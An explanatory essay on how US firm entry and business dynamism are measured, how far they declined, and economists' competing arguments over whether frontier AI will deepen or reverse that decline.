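# Will frontier AI deepen the long decline in firm entry and economic dynamism?

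## How firm entry is measured, how far it fell, and where it stands in 2026

Business dynamism is the rate at which firms start, grow, shrink and close, and at which jobs move between them. In the United States, it fell for about four decades. New firms made up a shrinking share of all firms. Over the same years, economists recorded higher markups, more concentrated industries and more spending on software, data and brands. The decline worries economists because young firms create many of the new jobs and established firms face little pressure in an industry without newcomers.

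Economists disagree about how frontier AI, meaning the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, will affect the long decline in firm entry. The models are expensive to build and depend on infrastructure that a few firms own, which could favour large firms. They also let one person do work that once took a small staff, which could make a business cheaper to start. Judging their effect requires knowing how many firms start each year, how the statistical agencies count them, and how much of the earlier decline the boom in business applications since 2020 has reversed.

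### The basic terms

An imaginary town with 100 employer firms (businesses with at least one employee on the payroll) has an entry rate of 9% if nine of them opened within the past year. Suppose the firms employ 1,000 people, and over the year new and growing firms add 120 jobs while shrinking and closing firms cut 100. Employment rises by only 20, but job reallocation, the sum of jobs created and destroyed, is 220, or 22% of employment. Job reallocation is a measure of dynamism, and it can be high when employment is flat or low when employment grows steadily.

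One of the firms is a bakery. Its oven cost $50,000 no matter how many loaves it bakes, so the oven is a fixed cost. Flour, power and labour for one more loaf cost $2, which is the marginal cost. If the loaf sells for $3, the markup (price divided by marginal cost) is 1.5. This markup doesn't necessarily mean a large profit, because the extra dollar on each loaf also has to pay for the oven. Much of the disagreement over rising markups is about whether they reflect higher profits or higher fixed costs. Concentration is the share of an industry's sales that its largest firms make. If the town's four biggest bakeries sell 60% of its bread, four-firm concentration is 60%.

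Suppose the bakery grows into a chain. Its recipes, ordering software, brand and training manuals are intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form. A second shop needs a second oven, but it can use the same software at almost no extra cost. Foundation models are an extreme case of this cost structure. A developer trains the model once, at great expense, and other firms pay a small fee each time they use it. A bookkeeping startup, for example, can use such a model to read invoices without training its own.

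The statistics also separate firms from establishments, which are single places of business. When a bakery chain opens its tenth shop, it adds an establishment but not a new firm.

### Four decades of decline

The standard source on American firm entry is the Business Dynamics Statistics, an annual Census Bureau series that starts in 1978 and covers only firms with employees. The share of those firms that were less than a year old fell from about 13% in 1980 to about 8% in 2018. The country has a little over five million such firms, so a drop of five percentage points amounts to more than 250,000 fewer startups a year.

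The rate has since risen. Newman and Fikri, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, put it at 8.9% for 2021, the highest since the Great Recession of 2007–2009, and counted more than 476,000 new firms. Births rose again in the year to March 2022. In *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, Decker and Haltiwanger (2024) found that they reached a pace not seen since before that recession. The newest edition of the series, which the Census Bureau announced in *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025), runs to 2023.

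Entry rates count firms, and most new firms stay tiny or close, so a fall in entry need not mean many fewer jobs. But in *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism* (2014), Decker, Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda found that startups account for about a fifth of gross job creation in the United States, and fast-growing firms, which tend to be young, for almost half. Firms aged five years or less employed 18.9% of workers in the late 1980s and 13.4% just before the Great Recession, and their share of job creation fell from 39% to 33%.

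Before 2000 the decline was strong in retail, where national chains were replacing family shops. Because a chain's branches are on average more productive and longer-lived than the shops they displace, the decline could be seen as fairly harmless. That interpretation fits the years after 2000 much less well. *Where Has All the Skewness Gone?* (2016), by the same four economists, examines the spread of firms' employment growth. In 1999 a firm at the 90th percentile grew about 31% faster than the median firm, and the gap between those two was 16% larger than the gap between the median firm and one at the 10th percentile. The fastest-growing firms were mostly young. By 2007 the upper gap was only 4% larger than the lower one, and it kept shrinking through 2011. There were fewer young firms, and those that did exist were less likely to grow fast. The decline had also spread to high-tech industries,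 whose startups had boomed in the 1990s. Losing fast-growing young technology firms is a greater threat to productivity than losing corner shops.

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates set the decline among its companions in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism* (2021), a list that later work on the subject often takes as its starting point:

1. Market concentration has risen.
2. Average markups have risen.
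3. Profits have risen as a share of national income.
4. Labour's share of output has fallen.
5. Labour's share has fallen most in the industries where concentration rose most.
6. The productivity gap between leading firms and the firms behind them has widened.
7. The firm entry rate has fallen.
8. Young firms' share of economic activity has fallen.
9. Job reallocation has slowed.
10. Firms' growth rates have become less spread out.

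Some of these trends are better established than others. Data on entry, the weight of young firms and job reallocation come from near-complete administrative counts, and few economists dispute the direction of these trends. Markups have to be estimated because firms do not report their marginal cost, and the estimates vary a good deal with the method. Economists also disagree about whether slow population growth, intangible capital or weaker diffusion of knowledge explains the changes.

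Other rich countries share part of the pattern. For the OECD, Calvino, Criscuolo and Verlhac compared 18 countries in *Declining Business Dynamism* (2020) and found that entry and job reallocation had fallen on average since 2000, mostly within narrowly defined industries rather than because activity had shifted to less dynamic ones. In *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal found that the productivity gap between leading firms and the rest had widened across OECD countries too. The European evidence on concentration, markups and labour's share is weaker and more contested than the American. The shared fall in entry is evidence against purely American explanations, such as a change in US antitrust enforcement, though entry could have fallen for different reasons in different countries.

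### What a business application is

An American business must get an Employer Identification Number from the Internal Revenue Service before it can hire. The Census Bureau counts the applications and publishes monthly totals within about two weeks of the month's end, making them the fastest official sign of new business activity. *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) defines several series, which differ greatly in how closely they track businesses that actually become employers.

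The broadest measure covers nearly all applications. It excludes trusts, estates, tax liens and a few kinds of applicant that rarely hire. There were 531,423 such applications in June 2026.

High-propensity applications, which Decker and Haltiwanger call "likely employers", are those with a feature that has been associated with hiring in the past. The applicant is a corporation, reports that it is hiring, gives a date for its first wages, or belongs to an industry such as restaurants, health care or certain parts of construction, manufacturing and retail. There were 149,714 of these applications in June, 28% of the total.

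The count of applications with planned wages is narrower still, because it includes only those that give a first wage date. There were 35,695 in June, less than 7% of all applications. A parallel series for applications from corporations stood at 43,346.

Projected business formations are forecasts from a Census Bureau statistical model. The bureau uses each application's characteristics to estimate its chance of becoming an employer, then adds up the estimates. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of 12 November 2026 reports 501,609 applications for October, of which the bureau projected that 27,867, or about 5.6%, would become employer firms within four quarters. Of June's applications, it expected 5.6% to become employers within four quarters and only 7.7% within eight.

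Many of the remaining applications probably lead to real one-person businesses. Partnerships and corporations need an employer identification number even if they never hire, and so does anyone who wants a business bank account. Decker and Haltiwanger cite earlier research finding that, among businesses without employees, those with a number take in about three times the revenue of those without. Most drivers and couriers work as sole proprietors and never request a number, so the applications are not a count of gig workers. However, the employer entry rate excludes one-person businesses, and the forty-year decline is a decline in employers.

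### The rise since 2020

Business applications fell when the pandemic began and then jumped, with likely-employer applications reaching an all-time high in July 2020. At first it was reasonable to doubt that the jump meant many new businesses, since laid-off workers might have been applying without firm plans, or existing companies might have been getting extra tax numbers. Decker and Haltiwanger (2023) reported that likely-employer applications in September 2023 were still more than 30% above their 2019 pace, and noted that such applications had historically tracked true employer births closely.

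The Business Dynamics Statistics count tax numbers under common ownership as one firm, so an old company with a new number is not recorded as a new firm. Firm births on this strict measure rose in both 2021 and 2022. In their 2024 update, Decker and Haltiwanger therefore treat the surge as real entrepreneurship with real hiring, which seems right on the evidence through 2022.

The number of new firms rose much more than the number of jobs in them because the average entrant was smaller, although existing firms had also shrunk and entrants had begun to recover their former size by 2022. New establishments, including new branches of existing firms, created roughly a million jobs a quarter from mid-2021 to the end of 2023. But closures also rose, and the net gain in jobs narrowed. A rise in closures is expected two years after a surge in new businesses, since young businesses often fail. Applications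 to start businesses likely to hire employees fell steadily from autumn 2023 to August 2024, but entry in high tech stayed strong.

Applications then climbed a second time. Their four-week average rose from close to 80,000 a week early in 2025 to nearly 130,000 just before Christmas, then fell to about 110,000 by the end of February 2026, according to *Application Accepted* by O'Trakoun (2026) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The Louisiana business newspaper Business Report, in *America’s startup boom is real, but it’s not creating as many jobs*, put applications in the first half of 2026 at a record 3.23 million. All of 2019 had about 3.5 million.

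How far above 2019 the country now stands depends heavily on the series.

| Series | Newest figure | Against the years before the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 501,609 (October 2026) | About 70% above the 2019 monthly average of roughly 290,000 |
| High-propensity applications | 149,714 (June 2026, new definition) | About 40% above 2019 in December 2025, on the old definition |
| Applications with planned wages | 35,695 (June 2026) | Monthly releases print no 2019 figure; down 7% from February to June 2026 |
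| Projected formations within four quarters | 27,867 (October 2026) | Releases print no 2019 figure; Decker and Haltiwanger judged predicted startups still elevated in 2024 |
| Establishment births, quarterly rate | 4.1% (2022) | 3.2% between the last two recessions |
| Firm entry rate | 8.9% (2021) | About 8% in 2018 |

The high-propensity row needs explaining because the Census Bureau changed the definition after December 2025. Fikri and Newman calculated that 2023 brought 484,000 more likely-employer applications than 2019, a rise of 37%, which implies about 109,000 a month in 2019. On the same old definition, the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, December 2025* (2026) gives 154,338 for that December, about 40% higher, and November was higher still, at about 179,000. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) explains that the bureau has since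 removed applications associated with internet sales from the high-propensity and corporate series, for every year back to the start, after reviewing which characteristics go with a high likelihood of forming an employer. Comparing a 2026 figure with an older published number for 2019 therefore mixes two definitions and understates the rise.

Retail had the largest increase in applications over its 2010–2019 average in O'Trakoun's comparison, from 33,515 a month to 76,926, and online sellers can apply for an employer identification number without planning to employ anyone. But applications also rose in other industries, from 33,700 to 74,748 in professional services, from 24,025 to 47,959 in construction, and from 14,623 to 33,371 in transport and warehousing. The total across all industries roughly doubled, and applications in the information industry, which contains much of software and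 media, rose in about the same proportion as everything else.

O'Trakoun finds this mix encouraging because the industries with the biggest increases in applications also tended to add jobs quickly between 1990 and 2019. That is fairly weak evidence about the new applicants, since an industry's job growth can come from its large firms. But applications with planned wages, which are a closer measure of hiring, fell by 7% between February and June 2026, while all applications rose by 7%. Four months is a short period and monthly figures are volatile, so this proves little by itself, but it is what one would expect if more people were founding businesses with no intention of hiring. Decker and Haltiwanger had already seen hints that pandemic-era applicants became employers somewhat less often than earlier ones.

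If every month matched June 2026, the Census Bureau's eight-quarter projection would yield about 490,000 new employer firms a year. Newman and Fikri's figures for 2021 imply a total of about 5.35 million employer firms, which would make the entry rate around 9%. Returning to the 1980 rate of 13% would take nearly 700,000 new firms a year. This estimate is crude, since some founders wait more than two years to hire and the annual statistics count only firms with employees in March, but no plausible correction would close a gap of 200,000 firms. The surge in new employers, as opposed to applications, has reversed perhaps a fifth of the decline.

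### Why the official counts disagree

Some accounts of a revival rest on establishment births, and here the evidence looks more dramatic. The White House's *New Business Surge* (2024) pointed to data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which births reached 4.1% of all establishments in 2022, against 3.2% between the Great Recession and the pandemic. Deaths stayed between 2.6% and 3.1%. (These are quarterly rates, so they do not compare directly with the annual entry rate for firms.)

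The federal government has two lists of business establishments, and their counts now differ widely. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (Cao, Hyatt and colleagues, 2026) compares them. For 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 9.2 million private establishments with employees and the Census Bureau reported about 7.5 million, a gap of roughly 1.6 million in the unrounded figures. In the early 2000s, both counts were about 6.5 million. During the 2010s, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a gain of more than a million establishments, while the Census Bureau recorded only modest growth. The agencies' employment counts have not diverged in the same way, and if anything the Census Bureau counts more workers, by up to 5%.

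The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics build their lists from different records. The Census Bureau starts from the quarterly payroll tax returns that employers file with the Internal Revenue Service, and uses surveys to learn which establishments belong to which firm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts from state unemployment insurance records and a report in which employers with several worksites list each one. Cao and colleagues linked the underlying records for 2004 to 2016, business by business, and could see where the extra establishments came from.

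Firms that appear on only one of the lists accounted for 53% of the widening, nearly all of it in services for the elderly and people with disabilities. In 2016 the labour records included 539,000 establishments in that industry that were missing from the Census Bureau's list, while only 6,000 on the Bureau's list were missing from the labour records. This is probably because a household that employs a home carer reports the carer's wages on a schedule to its own income tax return instead of filing a business payroll return, so the Census Bureau does not count it. If the household pays state unemployment insurance, however, it appears in the labour records as an employer.

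*New U.S. Business Establishments* (Decker 2024), a discussion of an earlier draft of the paper, explains that in 2013 the Bureau of Labor Statistics moved many such households from the private-household category into the care industry and treated each home as an establishment. A family that hires a carer therefore adds an establishment birth to the statistics, and may add a death when the carer leaves. An ageing population will produce many of these births, which are not startups in the usual sense.

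The rest of the gap comes from firms that both agencies record but divide into establishments differently. In professional and business services, 57,000 firms that the Census Bureau lists with one establishment each had 233,000 establishments in the labour records in 2016. Custom programming and computer systems design account for more than a third of the difference in that sector. One reason may be that a software company with staff in five states has to deal with five unemployment insurance systems, though Cao and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. Anyone looking for new AI firms would look in these industries, where a growing software company that reports more worksites could be mistaken for several new ones.

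The two agencies' data also differ on the size distribution of establishments. In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.1 million establishments with fewer than 20 employees and the Census Bureau counted 5.6 million, while the Census Bureau counted more of the very large ones. When Cao and colleagues ran a standard model of a tax on firing workers, it predicted an output loss of 5.0% with one agency's size distribution and 3.7% with the other's.

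None of this changes the finding that dynamism declined. As Decker persuasively argues, economists measure the decline through firms and jobs, seldom through the number of establishments, and its main trends look alike in both agencies' data. He also found that starting in 1995 and adding up the labour bureau's recorded openings minus closings does not reproduce its total. Part of the surplus was therefore never recorded as births, which makes the birth figures somewhat more trustworthy than the total.

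Establishment births are still weak evidence of a revival. An establishment birth may be a new company, a new branch of an old one or a family hiring a carer, and nobody has yet separated these for the 2020s because the linked records stop in 2016. The surge of 2021 and 2022 appears to have been real because the Census Bureau's count of firms rose too. For later years, a rise in establishment births isn't convincing unless firm births also rise to match.

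### How old the employer data are

The firm counts are also the slowest to be published. The Business Dynamics Statistics for 2023, which describe the year to March 2023, came out in September 2025. They were still the latest on the Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics (BDS) Data* page in September 2026. Data on establishment births come out sooner, and in April 2026 O'Trakoun had them through the second quarter of 2025.

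The recent figures in the formation series, including the 27,867 for October 2026, are projections. For its June 2026 release, the Census Bureau had payroll records only to the end of 2023. It needs a year of records after each application to count formations within four quarters, and two years to count those within eight, so its actual counts stop at applications from December 2022 and December 2021, respectively. The bureau normally adds another year of payroll records each December, but the update due in December 2025 slipped to February 2026.

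OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and generative AI could not have had any wide effect before then. The newest firm entry data end four months after the release, and the data on observed formations end one month after it. For the years since, the available evidence is applications, establishment births and predictions from a model fitted to earlier applicants, which estimates how often a given kind of application leads to a payroll. If AI now lets founders delay or avoid their first hire, the model will predict too many employers until it is refitted to new payroll records.

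## The case that AI will deepen the decline

Only a handful of American firms build frontier models, so the entry rate would not change noticeably if all but one of them closed. Concentration in the AI industry matters for business dynamism only if it also discourages people from starting firms in insurance, software or catering. Economists have written a good deal about why a few companies may come to control AI, but much less about why that would deter founders in other industries. The pessimistic case depends on both claims, and its weakest part is usually the argument that the first leads to the second.

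### The cost of building a model and the cost of running it

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) identifies three costs of a foundation model: the large one-off cost of training it, the smaller fixed cost of fine-tuning it for one purpose, such as reading medical notes, and the small cost of each query. The paper cites estimates that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years.

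A hypothetical example shows how such costs affect competition. A model costs $2 billion to build and $1 per million tokens to run (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A developer that sells 10^15 tokens over the model's life has an average cost of $3 per million, $2 for building and $1 for running. A developer that sells 10^16 tokens from an identical model has an average cost of $1.20. If the larger developer charges $1.50, it makes $3 billion. If the smaller one matches that price, it loses $1.5 billion.

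Now suppose that buyers together pay $20 billion more than the running cost of all the tokens they use. That would cover the development of ten models at $2 billion each, but only three if the next generation costs $6 billion each. Korinek and Vipra see this as a growing push towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several can. They add that better models also attract more spending, which has the opposite effect. If the $20 billion grows to $60 billion, the market can again support ten developers. They do not claim to know whether development costs or spending will grow faster.

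Prices can stay low at first despite high fixed costs. Once several developers have paid for their models, each gains by selling at any price above running cost, and Korinek and Vipra thought prices in late 2024 were close to that floor. They worry that AI will follow the path of many internet platforms, which went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses until most competitors gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

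None of this by itself harms a new insurance broker, who pays for tokens, not for building the model. Small customers can even benefit when a developer takes on large fixed costs, since they get for a few dollars something they could never have built. The argument applies to the broker only if using AI well also has a fixed cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fitting a model to an insurer's products and rules costs $500,000. An established company with a million customers would spend 50 cents per customer, while a newcomer with 5,000 customers would spend $100. How much this matters depends on how much fitting the work needs, and a general model that follows plain instructions needs less.

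### Data from the web and data from users

Each time someone uses a chatbot, the developer can see whether the person accepted the answer, corrected it or gave up. Training on those reactions improves the product, which draws more users, who supply more reactions. *Contested Ground* (2025), a study of early competition in generative AI, describes this loop as critical to the dominance of the big internet platforms, which became hard to dislodge even for a rival with a better product. A Network Law Review article on work by Thibault Schrepel and Sandy Pentland points out that more users also bring in money to pay for more expensive training.

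Before it has any users, a developer must gather an enormous body of text, images and code to train a general model, and this has become harder. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers, so a later entrant may have to license what the first developers collected freely. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data generated by other models or simulations, but generating it takes computing power, so it helps only those newcomers that can afford it.

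A rival can buy, copy or synthesise a one-time stock of text, but only companies that already have customers get data from use. This is why Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, locates market power more in control over future data than in the size of existing datasets. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, describe a similar loop for customers. In their model, a company that builds on one developer's system gains experience specific to it, which makes adapting that system cheaper next time and switching less attractive.

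The loop may not be strong for language models. Korinek and Vipra point out that one ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when another joins, unlike a member of a social network, and that user data is not the main source of improvement in the models. They also cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from users can favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of each extra batch of data falls steeply enough.

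Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright are the economists most often cited for the theory of the loop. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025) followed an earlier model of firms that learn from customer data. In that model, the leader's advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve, how much data each firm starts with, and whether firms learn by pooling many customers' data or from repeated use by the same customer. An accounting assistant that has learned one client's habits is hard for that client to leave, but it is no better than a rival's for a client who has used neither. Only pooled learning improves the product for new customers, and that advantage fades once the learning curve flattens.

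Researchers have not settled how often these conditions hold. ICLE, a law-and-economics centre generally wary of antitrust intervention, calls Hagiu and Wright's theory perhaps the fullest treatment of the subject but finds little empirical work to support data network effects. *Is data really a barrier to entry?* (2026), published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, goes further and calls the worry overstated.

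For firm entry outside AI, the data held by ordinary companies may be the bigger concern. Korinek and Vipra give the examples of a health-care provider that fine-tunes a model on its own treatment records, and a manufacturer that does so with years of data on its machines, product quality and suppliers. A clinic that opens next month can rent the same model but has no records to fine-tune it on. This argument doesn't depend on a concentrated AI industry, and it would hold even if tokens were free. It does depend on the records making a large difference to the model's results, which seems more likely in a factory or a hospital than in an online shop.

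### Control of chips, cloud and customers

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj doubt that secret knowledge will protect the leading developers. They start from a question the economist David Teece asked in 1986, which was why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. Part of his answer is appropriability, meaning how far an innovator can stop others from copying what it knows. The other part is complementary assets, the other things a company needs to turn that knowledge into something people buy, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. Where copying is easy, the profit goes to whoever owns those assets. For example, the formulation patents on synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market.

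Patents give AI developers little protection. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017, and much AI research may be too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better, since a developer can withhold a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its engineers have practical knowledge that isn't in textbooks. But engineers change jobs, and weights can leak. In March 2023 the weights of Llama, a model Meta meant to share only with approved researchers, appeared on a public forum. By Azoulay and colleagues' count, 30% of the language models that startups and academic groups introduced by the end of that year were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

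The leak did not stop people from adopting the leading companies' own models, and Azoulay and colleagues think complementary assets are the reason. They list six:

- computing infrastructure for training
- the capacity to serve a model to large numbers of users
- safety and governance procedures
- influence over the benchmarks by which buyers compare models
- training data that is not public
- the stream of data from users

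Meta planned to assemble 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which implied spending about $10 billion on chips alone. A company with that many chips still decides how to train the next version of its model, even if it gives the weights away. Google and Microsoft can also place their models in browsers and office software that people already use. Strict safety rules could widen the gap between these companies and new firms, as Europe's privacy regulation appears to have raised concentration among suppliers of web services.

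*A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) takes a more favourable view of the same ties between technology giants and model developers. It argues that these partnerships are most likely an efficient division of labour, in which the giants specialise in capital and computing and the developers in models and applications. This fits the experience of Anthropic and OpenAI, which reached the frontier without first building their own clouds. But such partnerships could still weaken developers' bargaining power later, since a developer that depends on one cloud provider may find that provider selling a competing model.

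Azoulay and colleagues expect the incumbents to confine newcomers to the application layer, where startups build services on top of other companies' models, much as app developers build on two companies' smartphones. They call the prospects for competition rather dim in the foundation layer and somewhat brighter in applications. But the Census Bureau counts an application startup as a new firm if it hires someone, so their prediction is compatible with a boom in entry.

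This implies decline only if the model's owner will take so much of the application builders' return, or threaten them so credibly, that fewer people try to build applications. The owner could do this by raising its price. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* warns that providers could also cut off a customer that competes with them, slow its service, or use its data to copy its product. Providers could favour some customers over others, too. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley access to GPT-4 before their competitors.

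Complementary assets can also lose their value. As possible causes, Azoulay and colleagues mention methods that adapt a large model without retraining all of it, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. They also allow that the decisive asset may not have appeared yet, because nobody knows what will limit the use of AI in farming or construction. In that case they would still expect a few firms to dominate, but some of those firms might be new.

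### Models that help to build their successors

Korinek and Vipra describe a further mechanism, which internet platforms lacked. Foundation models write code and help with research, so the laboratory with the best model can build the next one faster. When they wrote in 2024, Google reported that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories.

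If a hypothetical laboratory is six months ahead of its rival and its better model lets it work 20% faster, then after a year it will have done 14.4 months of work to its rival's 12, and its lead will have grown to 8.4 months. After two years the lead will be 10.8 months. But progress at the frontier may be harder than catching up. If each step takes the leader 20% more work than it takes the follower, its lead would not grow. Korinek and Vipra themselves say that the leader pulls away only if further progress does not become difficult too quickly. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help would leave every competitor behind.

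The leader must also keep its best model to itself, at least for a while, because a rival that can rent the model can use it for research too. Withholding it means giving up sales, which pay for the next round of training. Leads in AI have not lasted long so far. The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper, from September 2023, described a market with OpenAI well ahead, and they had to rewrite it within fourteen months because so many laboratories had caught up.

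If one laboratory did get far ahead of its rivals, the effect on founders could be larger than that of fixed costs or data. Instead of renting its model to insurance brokers, for example, the laboratory could run a brokerage itself. Korinek and Vipra observe that if AI becomes able to do any cognitive task, the market for foundation models would be the entire economy. This is the most extreme way AI could reduce the number of new firms, and also the most speculative. A laboratory would need licences, customers and someone to bear liability in each trade it entered, and it might well earn more by selling its model to founders than by replacing them.

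### What a dominant supplier can charge

Most writing on concentration in AI covers only the AI industry. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, extend the argument to the industry's customers. They model a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. In the sector that uses AI, many firms each sell their own variety of a product, and anyone can enter by paying a fixed cost F. A firm that adopts AI no longer needs unskilled workers. The supplier can charge a usage fee on each unit the firm produces and an access fee, φ, that each firm pays once regardless of output.

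Firms keep entering until a typical one earns just enough to cover its fixed outlay. This determines the number of firms:

N = E / (σ × (F + φ))

E is what households spend on the sector, and σ measures how readily they switch between varieties. Suppose households spend $1 billion, σ is 5 and entry costs $1 million. The sector then has room for 200 firms. Adding a $250,000 access fee to the entry cost cuts the number to 160. Firms pass the usage fee on to customers in higher prices, so if spending is unchanged there are still 200 firms. The usage fee reduces their number only by making the country poorer, so that households spend less.

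The supplier can raise its fees until a firm would do just as well without AI. With the invented figures, a firm will pay the $250,000 as long as AI leaves its unit cost, including the usage fee, at least about 5% below that of a competitor using the old method. If AI would cut unit costs by 30% with no usage fee, the supplier can raise that fee until only the 5% saving remains. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges this much, unless higher fees shrink its customers' income too much. As firms adopt AI, however, the workers they displace accept lower wages, which makes the old method cheaper and lowers what the supplier can charge.

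When firms can choose whether to enter a market, a monopoly supplier's flat fee keeps some of them out. The usual textbook case leaves out this effect because it treats the number of customers as fixed. In that case, the monopolist would take its profit through the flat fee and keep the usage fee low, since a flat fee does not affect how much each customer buys. A government that caps only one fee achieves little, because the supplier raises the other.

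Of the arguments that start from a concentrated AI industry, this one has the clearest link to entry elsewhere, and its assumptions are easy to see. The biggest is that there is only one supplier. Athey and Scott Morton accept that open models, new competitors or fast imitators might hold down the leaders' prices, and a customer who can switch will not pay the monopoly price. The fixed fee, which directly reduces entry in the model, currently matters less than the usage fee, because developers sell access largely by the token and a chatbot subscription is small next to the cost of opening a business. The model also assumes that AI profits go abroad, which fits Portugal better than the United States, though Athey and Scott Morton suggest that this also approximates a country where those profits reach few households.

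More important for the long decline, the model holds F constant, so AI doesn't make entry cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the cost of starting a firm from $1 million to $600,000. With the $250,000 access fee, there is room for 235 firms, more than before AI. A monopoly AI supplier could bring the number back to 200 by raising its fee to $400,000, but a supplier with close competitors could not. Athey and Scott Morton make the general point that AI can weaken established firms by lowering costs and helping others enter, but can also concentrate an industry if fixed costs rise. Tucker (2024), in *How does competition policy need to change*, thinks lower costs typically make competition easier, which is a reasonable presumption where nobody controls the price of the technology.

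### Products that grow alike

AI might reduce firm entry even if its suppliers had no market power. Founders expect to recover the cost of starting a business from the margin on each sale, and that margin depends on offering something a little different from competitors. If everyone designs with the same few models, their products may become more alike and their margins may shrink.

Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Centripetal Technology*, build this into a standard model in which two firms choose positions along a line of possible styles and then set prices. The middle of the line is the template, the style that AI produces most easily. As AI improves, four things change in the model. Buyers see smaller differences between products (t falls), departing from the template costs more (κ rises), each unit costs less to make (c falls), and the fixed cost of using AI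 goes up (F rises). The price and each firm's profit come out as:

price = c + t²/κ

profit = t²/(4κ) − F

If AI halves t and leaves κ alone, the markup over unit cost and the profit available to cover F both fall by three quarters. Customers pay less, but beyond some level of AI capability two firms can't both stay in business. With more than two firms, the number that can survive falls as AI improves. The derivation wrongly assumes that the firms jointly choose the distance between them, although in the set-up each chooses its own position. Solving for separate choices gives a smaller distance, but prices and profits still move in the same directions.

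This decline in entry would differ from that of the past four decades, which came with rising measured markups. Here, entry would fall because markups fall, so an economist who looked only at prices would think competition was improving.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes things more alike. Turegeldinova and colleagues cite a study of restaurants whose social media posts became more similar in wording and style when they had access to ChatGPT. When Italy banned the service in April 2023, measures of similarity among the affected restaurants' posts fell by 2–15%, and customers responded to the posts more. But restaurants with similar posts can still serve very different food. Turegeldinova and colleagues also discuss a model by Zhang, Chen and Guo in which variety grows once AI becomes creative enough, partly because human creators move away from what AI does well. Which effect is stronger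 may depend on how creative the models become, and the restaurant evidence comes from the models of 2023.

The rising fixed cost, F, is also an assumption. Turegeldinova and colleagues justify it by the expense of computing, model access and tools, but that expense falls mainly on companies that train or run frontier models. A two-person design studio pays for a subscription and may save a third person's salary. If F falls for such firms, their profit may rise or fall, depending on whether AI erodes their margins faster than it lowers their fixed cost.

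## The case that AI will reverse the decline

People who expect AI to reverse the decline focus on how much a founder must spend to find out whether a business works. They care less about who owns the frontier models, since most founders will never train one. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf observe in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that it can be almost impossible to know whether a product will succeed until someone has invested in it. If AI makes it much cheaper to find out, more people would probably try to start a business.

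### The free-entry condition

Economists usually assume that people keep starting firms until the expected payoff from one more attempt equals its cost. Athey and Scott Morton's formula for the number of firms in an industry also depends on this free-entry condition.

Suppose a founder has a 5% chance of building a business worth $2 million and otherwise ends up with nothing. An attempt is worth 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. If it costs $150,000, nobody tries. If AI cuts the cost to $60,000, each attempt brings an expected gain of $40,000, so many people enter. The successful ones compete for the same customers, cut their prices and earn less. Entry stops when success is worth only $1.2 million, because 5% of that is $60,000, which is what an attempt costs.

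Entry has risen, while prices and profits per firm have fallen. The theory predicts thin profits among new firms, so they are not evidence against this view. The economist Jose Carreño similarly found that startup activity has grown faster and prices have risen more slowly in industries where AI can do more of the work, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*. But the price gap opened around 2021, before ChatGPT, and price growth would also slow if AI merely cut existing firms' costs.

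The cost of trying includes the salary the founder gives up. If that salary is $60,000 of the original $150,000, the cost can't fall below $60,000 even if software and staff are free. For someone leaving a well-paid job, AI may also have to improve the odds of success or the payoff.

### How AI could make a business cheaper to start

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for competition authorities, covers industries that use AI rather than those that build it. It describes several ways AI could help newcomers.

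AI may reduce the money a founder needs before the first sale. A handful of engineers can now build and test software to show customers, which once took a sizeable team. The note cites a finding that developers completed coding tasks up to 55% faster with an assistant in 2023, when assistants were far weaker than they are now. Small firms can also make their own product images and advertisements instead of paying an agency. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) add in *Prompted to Start* that founders who need less outside finance have less reason to settle near venture capital investors.

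Startups may also need fewer specialists. In an experiment described in the OECD note, with more than 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, access to GPT-4 improved the performance of the weaker consultants by 43% and that of the best by 17%. According to the note, this suggests that AI can substitute for some experience, so a startup could manage with fewer senior people. But the consultants worked for a large company, which can use the same tool to get more from its own junior staff. Startups gain ground only if a lack of expertise was holding them back, as with an engineer who has a good product but doesn't know how to write a marketing plan.

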